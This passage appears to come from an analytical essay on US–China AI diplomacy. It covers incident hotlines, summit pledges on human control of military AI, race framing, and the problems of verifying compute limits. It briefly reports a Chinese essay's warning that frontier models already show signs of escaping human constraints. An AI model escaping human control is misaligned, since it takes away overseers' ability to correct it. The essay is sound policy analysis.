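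Neither text requires a government to report anything. Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether a hotline works depends on these details. The US and China already had a military hotline when the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but the Pentagon said China's defence minister declined to take its call.

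Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people on the Chinese side for an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They wanted the November session of the US–China AI dialogue to define what counts as a major risk and a severe loss of control. They also hoped to settle which incidents a government must report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. Such rules would go well beyond anything the presidents have announced.

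It is unclear whether that session took place. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin about the dialogue's future agenda still described the next session as due that month. Bessent had said earlier that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so Washington may have counted that meeting instead.

The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November quite differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a second agreement, that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

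China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima pledge, but it is weaker because only one of the two governments has announced it.

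RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The main issue left to settle there is trade, including the planned tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Neither government appears to have announced a plan for AI at the summit.

### Whether race talk held the talks back

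All of these steps came while the race talk and the chip controls continued. The Geneva talks took place seven months after the US tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and the Lima pledge came about two weeks before the next major round of controls. In November 2026, the US restricted renting chips abroad three days before Trump met Xi, and China still talked to him about AI. In one interview, Bessent both praised the agreement on military AI and said that American laboratories must keep their lead.

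This record is evidence against the view that governments must stop racing before they can cooperate. It is more consistent with the criticism that race framing keeps cooperation shallow, because no announced step would slow either country's AI or reveal much about it. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

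The agreements may be modest for other reasons. The dialogue is only a few months old, and the Cold War rivals also began with a hotline. Trump dislikes regulation, and neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping a stricter promise. The best test would be an offer that required both sides to give up some progress, such as a joint delay before using new models to build their successors. If a government could check the other's compliance but still refused because it feared losing the race, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

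### What Chinese officials say about AI risk

A trust dilemma depends on what each side thinks the other fears, so Chinese statements about AI's dangers matter even when they don't commit Beijing to anything. But Xi's call in September to keep AI under human control, which he repeated in Shenzhen, is a safe thing for a leader to say, so it doesn't show how large he thinks the danger is.

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such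 an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay suggests that at least part of the Chinese establishment sees a high *C*, in Roussel and colleagues' terms. An American official who believed this would have more reason to expect China to keep an agreement, but a suspicious one might think Beijing was publishing warnings to persuade the US to slow down. The essay is also a single article, and China's main AI plans still concentrate on spreading the technology through the economy. China would be more convincing if it gave something up, for example by delaying one of its own models.

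Beijing has also wanted other countries to take part, and Yuyuan Tantian's article listed a wider international framework among the aims for November. Britain has since proposed one. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

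The compact could give the US and China a place to discuss AI independently of their trade truce. But getting the US to join will be difficult. Eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump told the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

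### Checking that the other side complies

An agreement to hold back on AI would need a way for each side to verify that the other was complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that agreements are most likely to succeed when a technology's military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

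By both standards, controlling AI in general looks hopeless. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to control because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. If a country trained its largest models on computers kept separate from those its armed forces use, inspectors would learn few military secrets. Outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could add further checks. These needn't be perfect, because under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will cooperate.

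This is probably too optimistic. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. The 11% figure also comes from payoffs in which being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. A government that took the race framing seriously would demand much better proof.

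The existing promises would be especially hard to check. An army could remove the human from a decision with a software update that no outsider would see. If no reports came through the incident channel for a year, neither side would know whether the other had hidden serious incidents or had none to report.

Limits on compute would be easier to monitor, since chips are physical objects made by few companies. But Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the smuggled chips in China differ by about two-thirds of all the AI compute the country had at the end of 2025. An inspector with no better information could not tell whether China was keeping to a limit.

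Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC could narrow that range if buyers stopped hiding their purchases, but they cover only chips that the two companies sell. American export controls give China more reason to replace those chips with chips from its own factories. As it does, outsiders will have a harder time counting its compute and verifying any limit on it.
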